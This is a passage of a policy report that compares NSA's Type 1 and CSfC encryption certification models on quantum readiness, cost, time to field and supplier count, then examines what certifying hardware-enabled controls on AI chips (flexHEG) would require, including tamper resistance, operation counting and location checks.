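Both models also have to replace their key-exchange and signature methods before quantum computers can break them, on roughly the same timetable. In September 2022, NSA announced CNSA 2.0, an algorithm suite that keeps AES-256 but replaces RSA, Diffie-Hellman and the elliptic-curve methods. NIST published final standards for the main replacements, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures, in August 2024.

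NSA's timetable for national security systems allows exceptions, but the general dates are:

- *1 January 2027*: new equipment that agencies buy must support CNSA 2.0.
- *31 December 2030*: agencies must have phased out equipment that can't support it.
- *31 December 2031*: agencies must use the new algorithms.

In October 2026, less than three months before the first date, NSA's CSfC FAQ still required the old key-exchange and signature methods and described the move to quantum-resistant ones only as "anticipated". The FAQ is probably a poor guide to NSA's progress, because NSA doesn't keep it up to date. It uses the name Department of War, so someone edited it after September 2025, but it still says that the campus Wi-Fi package uses Suite B, which NSA replaced in 2015. The capability packages and protection profiles will determine when customers have to switch.

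Every VPN gateway on NSA's autumn 2024 list had received its certificate before NIST published the final standards, so no laboratory had tested the finished algorithms in any of them. Most of those certificates expired in 2025 or 2026, and vendors could at least have used the final standards when designing the successor products.

Much of the transition should happen as certificates expire. If NIAP certifies a gateway with only the old algorithms on 31 December 2026 and lists it for the maximum of three years, the gateway enters the archive at the end of 2029. Agencies would replace it by the end of 2030 under the one-year rule, which is on time, but some could keep it until the end of 2031 under the two-year rule, a year late. NSA can prevent that delay by making the new algorithms mandatory in every capability package by the end of 2029, because agencies must comply with the newest version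 when they renew.

Type 1 has no such timetable, and someone has to plan the replacement or upgrade of each kind of device. Some devices need fewer changes. The KG-204 storage encryptor, for example, gets its key from NSA, so it doesn't have to agree on one over a network. If its cipher resists quantum computers, as AES-256 is thought to, the stored data should be safe. The device may still need a new signature algorithm to check its software updates.

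Network encryptors are more exposed to quantum computers. Curtiss-Wright's list of classified algorithms includes FIREFLY, which CNSS described in its 2010 glossary as a key-management protocol built on public-key cryptography. Quantum computers threaten that kind of cryptography, but NSA hasn't published enough about FIREFLY for outsiders to be sure it is vulnerable.

Anyone can look up a commercial gateway's certificate and see which algorithms the laboratory tested. For Type 1 devices, outsiders know only what manufacturers choose to announce, so they can't tell whether NSA has already upgraded most of its important devices or still has many old ones to replace before the end of 2030.

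### One deep examination or several shallow ones

NSA examines a Type 1 device thoroughly but may not examine it again for many years. Laboratories examine commercial products less thoroughly, but manufacturers must submit new versions every two or three years to stay on the approved list. Which model is safer depends on how quickly an examination goes out of date.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose that a device's yearly chance of failure is lowest right after an examination and rises by g percentage points each year. If the next examination comes after T years, the average yearly chance is the starting chance plus gT/2. The numbers below are illustrative:

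| | Starting chance per year | Years between examinations | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 device | 0.2% | 15 | 0.2% + 7.5g |
| CSfC pair | 0.8% | 2 | 0.8% + g |

The two are equally safe on average when g is about 0.09. If the danger grows faster than that, the CSfC pair is safer, even though it starts out four times more likely to fail. If the danger grows more slowly, the deeply examined product is safer.

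The two probably differ in g. A commercial gateway gets new features and code with every release, which can introduce new bugs. Most Type 1 devices don't change, so they acquire no new bugs, and the danger grows only because attackers learn new methods. It probably grows slowly for a device that does one simple job in a locked case, and much faster for one with a complicated network interface that attackers can study remotely. NSA would do well to give devices of the second kind Type 1 certificates that expire.

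The model also assumes that every new examination resets the clock. That can't be taken for granted, because NIAP certified newer Ivanti versions in June 2025 while NSA's directive was still in force and a year after the auditors had complained. If a new examination doesn't look for what has changed since the last one, the CSfC pair keeps its higher starting risk and ages like a Type 1 device.

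## Cost, time to field and number of suppliers

NSA promotes CSfC as the fast option, and companies that sell commercial products say it is also cheap. Nearly all the published figures come from companies that sell Type 1 equipment, commercial equipment or both. Some of these figures compare the time to develop a new Type 1 device with the time to set up existing commercial products, which is bound to favour CSfC.

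### New products and approved ones

Estimates of the time needed to develop and certify a new Type 1 device range from 18 months to more than three years. A Curtiss-Wright white paper on Type 1 storage encryptors cites one developer's estimate of 18 months to two years for development and certification together. Curtiss-Wright sells both Type 1 and CSfC storage units (*NSA CSfC vs Type 1 Encryption*), so it has little reason to exaggerate in either direction. Jennifer Keenan, then a marketing manager at Mercury Systems, wrote in *Government urges defense companies to keep pace with rapid changes* (2019) that a Type 1 device can take more than three years and millions of dollars to qualify. Her article also promotes Mercury's storage drive for CSfC systems.

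Curtiss-Wright has been less careful elsewhere. Davis (2019) wrote in *Protecting top-secret data with NSA-approved COTS encryption* that CSfC takes months and costs a fraction as much as Type 1, which he said takes "multiple years and millions of dollars". Paul Davis managed the company's storage products and was promoting the DTS1, its CSfC storage unit. A year later he co-wrote the white paper with the lower estimate.

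For commercial products, NSA says that a NIAP evaluation can take less than 90 days and must not take more than 180. The time depends on how complicated the product is, how much evidence the manufacturer has already prepared and whether a laboratory has staff available. The limit doesn't cover product development, and the manufacturer also needs a FIPS certificate and NSA's agreement to list the product. Keenan repeats a rumour that more than half of the companies that start a Common Criteria evaluation drop out. If that is roughly true, 180 days is a realistic estimate only for well-prepared manufacturers.

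General Dynamics says that customers can order already certified Type 1 devices through standard government contracts or directly from the manufacturer, while a CSfC system takes several months to design and even longer to register. General Dynamics sells Type 1 devices, but Keenan, who was selling the CSfC alternative, partly agreed. She wrote that NSA has to review every CSfC application separately, even if another customer has already combined the same components in the same way. NSA gives no standard time for registration and says it varies with the paperwork, the number of deviations and the priority of the mission.

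| | Type 1 | CSfC |
|---|---|---|
| New product | 18 months to more than three years | Up to 180 days in evaluation, plus development, FIPS testing and NSA's own review |
| Approved product | The time to order and deliver it | Several months to design the system, then registration |

An agency that can use an existing Type 1 device will therefore often have it working sooner than a CSfC system, provided the manufacturer can deliver. CSfC is much faster when no suitable Type 1 device exists or when the agency wants technology that came out last year.

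### What Type 1 encryptors cost

Viasat, which makes Type 1 network encryptors, publishes its list prices. The figures below come from its *KG-250X Product Family MSRP Price List* (2025), *KG-255X Product Family MSRP Price List* (2025) and *IPS-250X Product Family MSRP Price List* (2026).

| Encryptor | Speed, both directions combined | Highest level | Price | Warranty included | Each extra year |
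|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-250X | 200 megabits per second | Top Secret, including compartmented intelligence | $13,860 | 3 years | $1,130 |
| IPS-250X | 200 megabits per second | Secret | $15,120 | 3 years | $1,130 |
| KG-255X | 2 gigabits per second | Top Secret, including compartmented intelligence | $26,370 | 5 years | $2,850 |

The IPS-250X is a CHVP device, the grade with lighter custody rules. Its purchase price is $1,260 higher than the KG-250X's, although it is only for information up to Secret. A KG-250X with rugged military connectors costs $26,510, and a six-foot cable for controlling it remotely costs another $5,680. Each encryptor comes with training for two people, and a one-day course for up to ten costs $6,330.

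Other prices are older. Viasat's *KG-250XS Product Family MSRP Price List* lists a small encryptor at $8,900, and its *KG-142 Product Family MSRP Price List* lists one configuration of a much faster model at $71,400. General Dynamics' undated brochure, *TACLANE Encryptor (KG-175)*, offered a newer Taclane for $6,950 to customers who traded in an old one. This was advertised as a saving of about $3,000, so the usual price was probably close to $10,000. Large customers may pay less than these prices because Viasat offers volume discounts.

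### Which model costs less to own

General Dynamics says that CSfC components are cheaper to buy but that the whole system costs more over its life. *NSA Type 1 Products vs. Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC)*, a sponsored article on the website of AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, says instead that CSfC costs more at first but much less after several years. Neither gives figures. The article ends by recommending that readers talk to a CSfC integrator or vendor, so its sponsor probably had as much to gain as General Dynamics.

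General Dynamics and the AFCEA article disagree less about the purchase price than it seems. General Dynamics describes the price of individual components, and says in the same quiz that extra layers raise the initial purchase cost. The AFCEA article describes the cost of the whole system, which it says needs at least half a dozen components from different vendors. Both descriptions fit a system with cheap parts and a high total cost.

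General Dynamics and the AFCEA article disagree mainly about running costs. General Dynamics counts regular maintenance, yearly software licences, re-registration and a separate help desk for each product. The AFCEA article counts what customers save on specialist training, guards and dedicated communication lines. The saving on guards is doubtful, because the article assumes that every Type 1 device is classified and needs constant guarding, which isn't true of CHVP devices. General Dynamics also says that agencies must protect CSfC equipment at the same classification level as the information it handles. NSA says only that the capability packages and protection profiles specify the physical security requirements.

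NSA is also cautious about cost, saying that savings "may be realized" through competition and products that agencies can deploy quickly. It does see a "strong business case" for using CSfC to replace a protected distribution system, though it still advises customers to do their own cost analysis. A protected distribution system is a cable route with enough physical protection to carry unencrypted classified information.

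*Predicting Total Life Cycle Cost for Commercial Solutions for Classified* (2025), a George Washington University thesis, uses a simulation to predict the lifetime cost of a CSfC project and finds that it is on average 70% higher than the initial cost. It attributes this to combining fast-moving commercial technology with slow, rigid Defense Department procedures. The finding supports General Dynamics's point about the size of the running costs, but it doesn't show that Type 1 is cheaper, because the 70% figure covers only CSfC.

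### A formula for the cost per unit

The cost of a Type 1 device depends heavily on how many customers share the cost of developing it. Normally only the first customer pays for development and certification, as with the KG-204. Averaged over everyone, the cost per unit is

**D/N + P + W**

where D is the cost of development and certification, N the number of units the manufacturer sells, P the unit price and W the cost of extending the warranty to the end of the device's life. The cost of protecting one site with CSfC is

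**2c + T(s + R/n) + X**

where c is the price of one component, T the number of years in service, s the yearly licences and support, R the yearly cost of the staff who keep the system registered, n the number of sites sharing that registration, and X the cost of replacing components that NSA removes from its list. CSfC has no D because the manufacturer recovers its development and evaluation costs from all its customers, most of whom have nothing to do with classified data. NSA and NIAP don't charge for overseeing an evaluation either, though the laboratory does.

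"Millions of dollars" is too vague to put into the formula, so suppose D is $20 million. Military budgets suggest this isn't too high. The U.S. Air Force's *Combat Survivor Evader Locator* (2017), a budget document for a radio that downed aircrew use to call for rescue, appears to show about $28 million in fiscal 2017 and $22 million in 2018 for modernising the radio's encryption. Boeing was to develop hardware and software, so some of the money probably paid for changes to the rest of the radio.

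Suppose also that an agency buys a KG-250X and extends its warranty to the maximum of seven years. P + W is then $13,860 plus four extra years at $1,130 each, or $18,380. Two CSfC gateways, at an invented price of $5,000 each, would cost $10,000. The last column shows how much the agency could spend each year on running and replacing the gateways before CSfC became more expensive.

| Type 1 units sold | D/N | Seven-year cost of one Type 1 unit | Break-even yearly cost of a CSfC site |
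|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $100,000 | $118,380 | $15,480 |
| 2,000 | $10,000 | $28,380 | $2,630 |
| 20,000 | $1,000 | $19,380 | $1,340 |
| Someone else has already paid D | $0 | $18,380 | $1,200 |

With 200 units, CSfC is almost certainly cheaper. With 20,000 units, D hardly matters, and the same would be true of security hardware for AI chips if manufacturers produced it in large numbers. The table may slightly overstate the cost of Type 1, since a manufacturer that paid for its own development has already included some of D in the price. But the table also leaves out the cost of the custodians who look after Type 1 devices and keys.

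If the 70% from the thesis applied to these two gateways over seven years, they would cost $1,000 a year to run, and CSfC would be slightly cheaper even in the last row. It would no longer be cheaper if the initial cost per site were more than about $10,800. A system with half a dozen components would probably cost more than that, unless many sites shared some of them.

Registration also costs much more per site in a small system. If it takes $30,000 of staff time a year, that comes to $15,000 per office for a link between two offices, but $300 per office for a network of 100. An agency with two offices and a suitable Type 1 device on the market should probably buy the device.

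X is the hardest term to estimate. A CSfC system that lasts seven years will probably need new approvals at least once, even under the more generous of NSA's two rules on archived products. Buying both gateways again would cost $1,430 a year at these prices, which is more than the break-even figure in the last two rows. But the listings are for particular software versions, and several Cisco Catalyst switches have been listed with version 17.9 and later with 17.12. A customer with one of those switches may need only a software upgrade.

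### How many suppliers there are

Curtiss-Wright names three companies that publicly offer Type 1 storage encryptors: General Dynamics, Viasat and L3Harris. Mercury has since announced one as well. General Dynamics and Viasat also sell Type 1 network encryptors.

NSA's CSfC components list included more than 20 companies in a copy with certificates up to September 2024. That sounds like a much more competitive market, but an agency needs products of a particular kind, and some kinds had very few suppliers:

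| Kind of product | Companies on the list |
|---|---|
| VPN gateways | 7 |
| Drives with hardware encryption | 7 |
| Software that encrypts whole drives | 3 |
| MACsec devices | 2 |
| File encryption | 1 (Samsung) |
| Certificate authorities | 1 (Information Security Corporation) |

Four other categories, including email clients, had no products. Cisco accounted for eight of the 15 entries for VPN gateways. Seven companies can be paired in 21 ways, but NSA approved DataSoft's gateway for tactical use only, which leaves 15 pairs for an ordinary office. An agency that wanted MACsec in both layers, with a different manufacturer for each, had to use Cisco and Aruba.

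CSfC still gives a customer more room to bargain or to leave a supplier. In September 2011 the Defense Information Systems Agency (2011) announced it would buy eight Taclane encryptors from General Dynamics without competition. Viasat's devices follow the same government standard, High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor (HAIPE), so an agency could in principle have considered them for some of the same work. CSfC, however, has no equivalent guarantee that products from different companies will work together. NSA says its packages make this easier but tells customers to test it themselves.

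Viasat also seems to have more foreign customers than Curtiss-Wright's warnings about exports suggest. It charges an extra $1,000 per unit to prepare an encryptor for New Zealand, Australia, the United Kingdom, NATO or coalition countries.

### Programmes that waited for encryptors

The clearest recent example is a delay at the Space Development Agency, which buys large numbers of small satellites for the US military. It planned to launch the first satellites of a group called Tranche 1 in September 2024, but SpaceNews reported that the target had moved to March or April 2025. Derek Tournear, then the agency's director, blamed the delay on two components, the laser terminals that connect the satellites and the encryption devices that need NSA certification. According to SpaceNews, he said vendors had struggled to increase production.

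That date slipped too. In March 2025 an official told DefenseScoop (2025) that encryption devices were "limited and subject to approval outside SDA". Breaking Defense's *SDA again postpones launch of first operational data relay missile warning satellites* (2025) reported that vendors had trouble getting the devices approved. The first launch was on 10 September 2025, about a year late.

Encryptors can't account for the whole year of delay. The official also mentioned the laser terminals and a propulsion supplier with business problems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) that the agency had overestimated the readiness of some technology, including the spacecraft, and that extra work by contractors added to the delays. Machi's *Software Readiness Issue Pushes Next SDA Launch To 2026* reports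 that software then delayed the third launch. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months of delay the encryptors caused.

The size of the order helps explain the shortage. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Development Agency Faces Challenges Scaling its Growing Constellation*, four companies were building 154 satellites for Tranche 1. If each satellite needs at least one encryptor, manufacturers had to deliver at least 154 in a short time. The main older missile-warning constellations had between 10 and about 20 satellites each, so nobody had needed a large production line before. The agency couldn't easily switch to CSfC, because no capability package covers satellite control links. A second supplier with a certified device in production would have helped more.

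The Joint Tactical Radio System, a Pentagon programme for software-based military radios, had a different problem. According to Nextgov's *Defense radio program not fully tested, GAO reports* (2008), GAO found that NSA certification was causing difficulties for the programme's handheld and backpack radios. Developers were writing the software that controls the radio signal while the security requirements were still changing. Working closely with evaluators from the start doesn't help much in that situation.

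NSA did certify the programme's vehicle radio, which Boeing was developing, on 23 March a few years later, but Defense Daily reported that the programme was over as of 31 March. Certification was not necessarily the reason, since the radio programme already had cost overruns and delays in 2005. Still, in the formula's terms, the government had paid D for a radio with an N close to zero. CSfC customers mostly leave that risk to the manufacturers.

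### Speed and bulk

General Dynamics Mission Systems says that a single Type 1 device works at close to the connection's full speed, while CSfC's extra layers add delay. It gives no measurements, but some of the overhead can be calculated. With IPsec and AES in its usual mode, each layer typically adds 56 bytes to a packet: 20 for the new IP header, 16 for IPsec's own header and counter, 4 for padding and 16 for the check that detects tampering.

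| Packet | Unencrypted | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short voice packet | 60 bytes | 116 bytes | 172 bytes |
| Large data packet | 1,300 bytes | 1,356 bytes | 1,412 bytes |

If a Type 1 device adds about as much overhead as one commercial encryption layer, a voice call needs 48% more capacity under CSfC than under Type 1, and a large file transfer needs 4% more. The difference matters on a crowded radio or satellite link but hardly at all on an office fibre connection.

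The delay is probably small too. Each packet passes through four gateways instead of two encryptors. If each gateway took 0.1 milliseconds, the two extra ones would add 0.2 milliseconds, compared with the roughly 20 milliseconds light takes to travel through 4,000 km of fibre. Type 1 customers can also have trouble with slow connections, and Viasat sells them accelerator software for $2,530 per encryptor.

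The extra equipment is a bigger drawback in a vehicle or aircraft, though it can be small. Curtiss-Wright's DTS1, which has both layers in one unit, weighs three pounds, according to Davis. An agency that wants two different manufacturers may have to find space and power for two devices.

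## What a certifier of AI chip controls would have to establish

A certifier of AI chip controls would first have to decide what the certificate should guarantee. An encryptor has one well-understood job, but the security hardware proposed for AI chips would check compliance with rules that governments haven't written yet, on chips that manufacturers replace every year or two.

The most fully developed proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the guarantee processor and secure enclosure that Petrie and colleagues describe. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned their overview and two companion volumes. The engineering volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), lists 25 design goals, from accurate timekeeping to compatibility with liquid cooling.

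### What the guarantee processor can read and block

The guarantee processor could draw on the AI chip's working memory, the instructions sent to it, its traffic with other chips, its built-in performance counters and its power use. Power use is hard to fake without altering the hardware, but it only roughly indicates what the chip is calculating. Petrie and Aarne would combine several sources, so that anyone cheating would have to fake all of them consistently.

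In its simplest use, the processor only signs statements, and the owner decides whether to send them to anyone. If the processor enforces rules, for example by refusing to pass data to the chip or by stopping it when a licence expires, it needs better physical protection, because an owner who breaks the device open must not end up with an AI chip that works without the rules.

Suppose a rule bans training a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of an AI chip. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of every chip whose work has contributed to its data, with a count of each chip's operations. It attaches this list to all data it sends. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list and, for chips already there, keeps the higher count.

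The separate counts prevent double counting. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back, a single running total on chip A would reach 5,000 because it would count A's 2,000 operations twice. The list gives the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list of a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

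An owner could still export a half-trained model, bring it back disguised as training data and restart the operation count from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for outside data, or that the hardware make the owner wait before using it. With a three-month wait, an owner who split 10^27 operations across ten permitted runs would have to wait nine times, for a total of more than two years.

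Other rules, such as a ban on a particular training method, are harder to check. The processor could keep logs for human auditors, look for suspicious patterns, or let the owner use only approved software. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising research direction is to have the developer declare each operation as it happens and the processor recompute a random sample.

The proposed processor would ideally have about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, enough to recheck one of the chip's 192 identical computing units. If it rechecked a random 1/192 of all operations and the owner falsified 1,000 of them, the chance of missing every one would be about 0.5%. This works only if the processor reads the real inputs and results, which depends on where engineers put it.

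### Integrated, retrofitted and interlock designs

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding these functions to AI chips:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated: build the processor into the AI chip or its circuit board | Hardest to tamper with | Needs the chip's manufacturer and can't protect existing chips |
| Retrofitted: add or replace a part in an existing server | Works with chips already in use | An owner can detach it more easily |
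| Firmware: reprogram small processors already in the server | Needs no new hardware | Auditors can't easily check a proprietary chip |
| Software: run the checks on the server's main processor | Quickest to deploy | The owner can simply run different software |

An interlock is a guarantee processor on the only path by which data enters or leaves the AI chip. Engineers could integrate or retrofit one. Its advantage is that a certifier doesn't have to trust the AI chip, because the interlock can treat the chip as a black box and encrypt whatever comes out. But it has to keep up with the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips would take about 3% of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%.

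For a retrofit, Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Companies other than Nvidia can make network cards, and Amazon already uses its own. But in Nvidia's large Blackwell systems, 72 chips exchange data over separate links that bypass the network card. The card could compensate by reading the chips' memory directly, but they warn that a sophisticated owner might feed it false readings. A certificate for the card alone would therefore be weaker than one for an interlock that handles all of a chip's traffic.

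### An owner who may be the attacker

The owner of an AI chip, unlike an encryptor's customer, may gain if the security device fails. NSA can tell its customers to lock the equipment room, install patches and report damage, and the main danger is that they do it badly. A certificate for a guarantee processor has to hold even if the owner deliberately does the opposite.

The owner also controls the power supply, the cooling and the network connection. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone disturbs a chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature on its software, so that it accepts forged software. A foreign army that captures an encryptor might try this once or twice before its enemy changes the keys. The owner of 10,000 AI chips can practise for years, ruin a few hundred of them, and use the successful method on the rest.

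An agency guards its encryptor's key to protect its own data, but a guarantee processor has to keep its signing key secret from its own owner, because anyone who extracted that key could sign any statement with it.

How hard a chip's owner will try to defeat the controls depends on who the owner is. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to cheat only if it can avoid being caught, and to involve few people because any of them might talk. They cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests, as a warning. A state that is secretly breaking a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists, and may have helped to design the device. A state that openly leaves a treaty could use thousands and wouldn't care about leaving traces, so only a device that disables the chip would stop it.

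The owner has reason to be suspicious too. A government that accepts these devices in its data centres will worry that a rival has built in a way to spy on its models or switch off its chips. The certifier would therefore have to convince both the regulator and the owner that the other can't cheat.

### Six claims to certify

The 25 design goals reduce to roughly six claims that a certifier would have to support with evidence, some of which the engineers would rather treat as practical matters:

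| Claim | Example of what would make it false |
|---|---|
| The owner can't evade the rule | The owner splits one large training run into several that look unrelated |
| The owner's secrets don't leak | Changes in the device's power use reveal details of a model |
| The device has no hidden function | A designer or factory worker has added a way to sabotage the chip |
| Only authorised parties can change the rules | Someone steals the signing keys and installs a weaker rule |
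| The device doesn't stop the chip wrongly | A faulty sensor reports a break-in that never happened |
| Inspectors would detect tampering by a state | A government laboratory opens the enclosure and reseals it without a trace |

The first claim is hard to support, as the operation counter shows. A certifier would have to examine the counting method as well as the circuits, because the export trick works even on a device with no defects.

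### Keeping the owner's secrets

The guarantee processor can read nearly everything about a model, which makes it well suited to spying. To limit this risk, the design does the checking on the device and sends out only a conclusion. A certifier would have to test whether the device's timing or power use reveals more than that conclusion. Licences can arrive through a data diode, which physically carries data in one direction only, so that nothing leaves by the same route.

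AI chips often send the same data to many others, so Petrie and Aarne would have each chip encrypt its output once, with a key that all the receivers share. An attacker who takes over one receiver can read everything sent under the keys that receiver holds, and can also pose as the senders. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of what they have sent, which would expose the impostor but wouldn't stop the attacker from reading the data.

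### Hidden functions and the case for open source

Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so that experts from rival states can look for backdoors themselves. This is feasible because the guarantee processor is a small, separate part, so its maker can publish its design without revealing how the AI chip works. Aarne and Petrie (2025) add in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the volume on treaties, that secrecy would protect little anyway, because the main attackers would be the member states, which would already know the design.

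Aarne and Petrie doubt that publication alone would satisfy a suspicious government. They mention two American encryption standards that people suspected NSA of weakening, even though both designs were public from the start. The designers of the first, DES, didn't explain some of its internal tables. Suspicion lasted until the 1990s, when IBM revealed that the tables resisted an attack that academics hadn't discovered when DES was designed. The second was a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output, and NIST dropped it in 2014. Aarne and Petrie therefore want the designers of chip controls to justify every choice to experts from the other side, which would probably have settled the DES question years earlier.

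Publishing a design also doesn't show that a factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors test about one in every 1,000 finished devices and scan some of those in detail to compare them with the published design. If someone slips n altered devices into production, the chance that inspectors pick at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^n:

| Altered devices | Chance that at least one is in the sample |
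|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every altered device they pick. Sampling would work well against a state that wants to train a forbidden model, which would need thousands of altered devices, but it would be nearly useless against a thief who wants to copy one model, because a single altered device may be enough.

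If governments can't agree on one processor, Aarne and Petrie also suggest that two rival blocs could each make their own version, and the device would lock if the outputs differed. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs, or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

### Updates and wrongful stops

A guarantee processor would accept a new rule only if at least k out of n named parties had signed it. With a threshold of five out of seven, a thief with four stolen keys could not get a new rule accepted, but any three parties could block an urgent security fix by refusing to sign. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update, and a certifier would have to check each threshold and how the parties guard their keys.

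Owners may also refuse updates they don't like. The proposed remedy is a licence that expires, say, every three months and names the oldest version the chip may run, so an owner could avoid a new rule for at most three months. Owners might want some protection in return, such as a minimum level of use that no later vote could take away. But if that permanent part had a flaw, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation.

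Wrongful stops matter more for AI chips than for encryptors because AI chips are expensive and work in large groups. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training one of its Llama 3 models on 16,000 chips, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. Technicians can't easily repair a chip in a sealed enclosure, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips or choosing a smaller enclosure. They also want false alarms to be rare but don't say how rare. If false alarms destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year.

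Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A foreign government might reasonably care more about this feature than any other. To confirm it, a certifier would have to show that no electrical connection allows a remote trigger, which is easier than showing that a large program has no bugs.

### Tampering by a state

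A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one reacts as soon as it detects tampering. In a typical responsive design, a fine mesh of wires surrounds the electronics, and sensors measure its electrical resistance. If a drill cuts a wire, the resistance changes and the device erases its keys. To disable the AI chip as well, the device could release a surge from charged capacitors, blow microscopic fuses or ignite a tiny amount of explosive-like material on the chip's surface. A battery keeps the sensors running if the owner cuts the power.

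AI chips are harder to enclose securely because they run hot. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts, so its enclosure needs openings for air or liquid, or a wall thin enough to let the heat through. Either makes the enclosure easier to attack.

The evidence from existing products is thin. In April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest physical-security rating under the FIPS standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about the devices' defences. Such secrecy is normal in physical security, but it is hard to reconcile with an open-source enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they can't estimate the cost per device.

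For this reason the sixth claim should be about detection. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommends the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard for nuclear material, under which cheating has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Ansari argues that even a state can't practically open and edit thousands of chips one by one, and that a flaw inserted at the factory is the greater danger because it would reach every unit. Seals, cameras and surprise inspections would help, though Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals have reportedly proved beatable. A certifier would therefore have to assess the inspections along with the device.

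### How far the technology has got

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware-related ways of governing AI computing and found export controls, physical inspections and cloud companies' records already usable. Ansari graded FlexHEG statements and counters for operations on the chip as still needing research, meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne do mention a prototype that measures power use, and Petrie and colleagues mention one for testing a model without revealing the model or the test, but neither is a complete device in an enclosure.

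The estimates of development time vary with the design:

- *Retrofitted*: two to four years if the parts fit existing systems easily. Petrie and Aarne think a project costing $10 million to $100 million could do it, and their estimates for its four parts add up to between 50 and 90 years of work by one person, before anyone joins the parts together.
- *Integrated*: 3.7 to 7.9 years. This includes up to four years to change the leading chip designs, and about three or four more before older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced models.

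Ansari cites another estimate, of 18 months to four years for development and four more years to reach widespread use. Counting from April 2026, widespread use would come between late 2031 and 2034. The flexHEG design goals included large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks realistic only for simple measures such as seals and cameras.

Location checks are the closest to being ready for use. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than about 2,000 km through fibre there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting its key and putting the key in a computer beside the server. Even this check therefore depends on the enclosure to protect the key. Ansari cites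 an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The original bill would have required location verification on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. That December, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate where its chips are. Such software helps honest customers prove that they still have their chips, but smugglers won't install it.

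*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that reliable location checks could let the United States keep selling chips to countries it might otherwise restrict. China has been less receptive to such ideas. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any, but neither side had an independent certificate to support its position.

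Petrie and colleagues also hoped that US export rules, in particular a January 2025 framework that set security conditions for some foreign data centres, would create demand for secure chips. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that framework.

### What sceptics say

Some sceptics think controlling AI chips is hopeless whatever the hardware can do. Ansari cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling computers in general. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. Aarne and Petrie reply that nobody is likely to train the most powerful models on home computers, so governments can concentrate on data centres. This is reasonable for the largest models, but it means a certificate is worth little unless somebody also keeps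 track of uncertified chips.

Better algorithms raise a similar problem, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability. A limit of 10^26 operations might be sensible now and far too high in three years. Governments can lower the limit through updates, which is a good reason to want flexible rules. Aarne and Petrie expect owners of the most computing power to stay ahead in any case. A certifier could confirm that the device enforces a limit correctly, but not that the limit is sensible.

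No device can detect its user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching software for weaknesses. The chip does the same calculations whether its user plans to repair the weaknesses or exploit them, so a certificate should never imply that a chip cannot be misused.

The sovereignty objection is harder to answer with engineering. A device that can stop a country's chips gives power to whoever signs the licences, and countries that import their chips won't welcome that. Requiring several governments to sign would spread the power. A device that only verifies wouldn't give anyone that power, but it couldn't stop a state that decided to leave the agreement.

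Petrie's co-author David Dalrymple originally imagined a flawless device that would enforce agreed rules by itself, without reporting its location or activity to any authority. Petrie and colleagues dropped that version because they concluded that nobody could justify so much trust in an untested technology. Early devices would need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of each chip's owner and location. This makes the proposal less private but much easier to certify, because inspectors could catch some of the attacks that the device misses.

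## Which model fits AI chip controls

Inspectors can catch some of what a guarantee processor misses, so the certificate doesn't have to rule out every attack. The people who rely on it must still find it convincing, and a rival government will want different evidence than a US export official will. Aarne and Petrie make several arguments that bear on the choice between NSA's two models, but they are discussing how to design chip controls, so applying those arguments to Type 1 and CSfC is an inference.

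### The case for one deep examination

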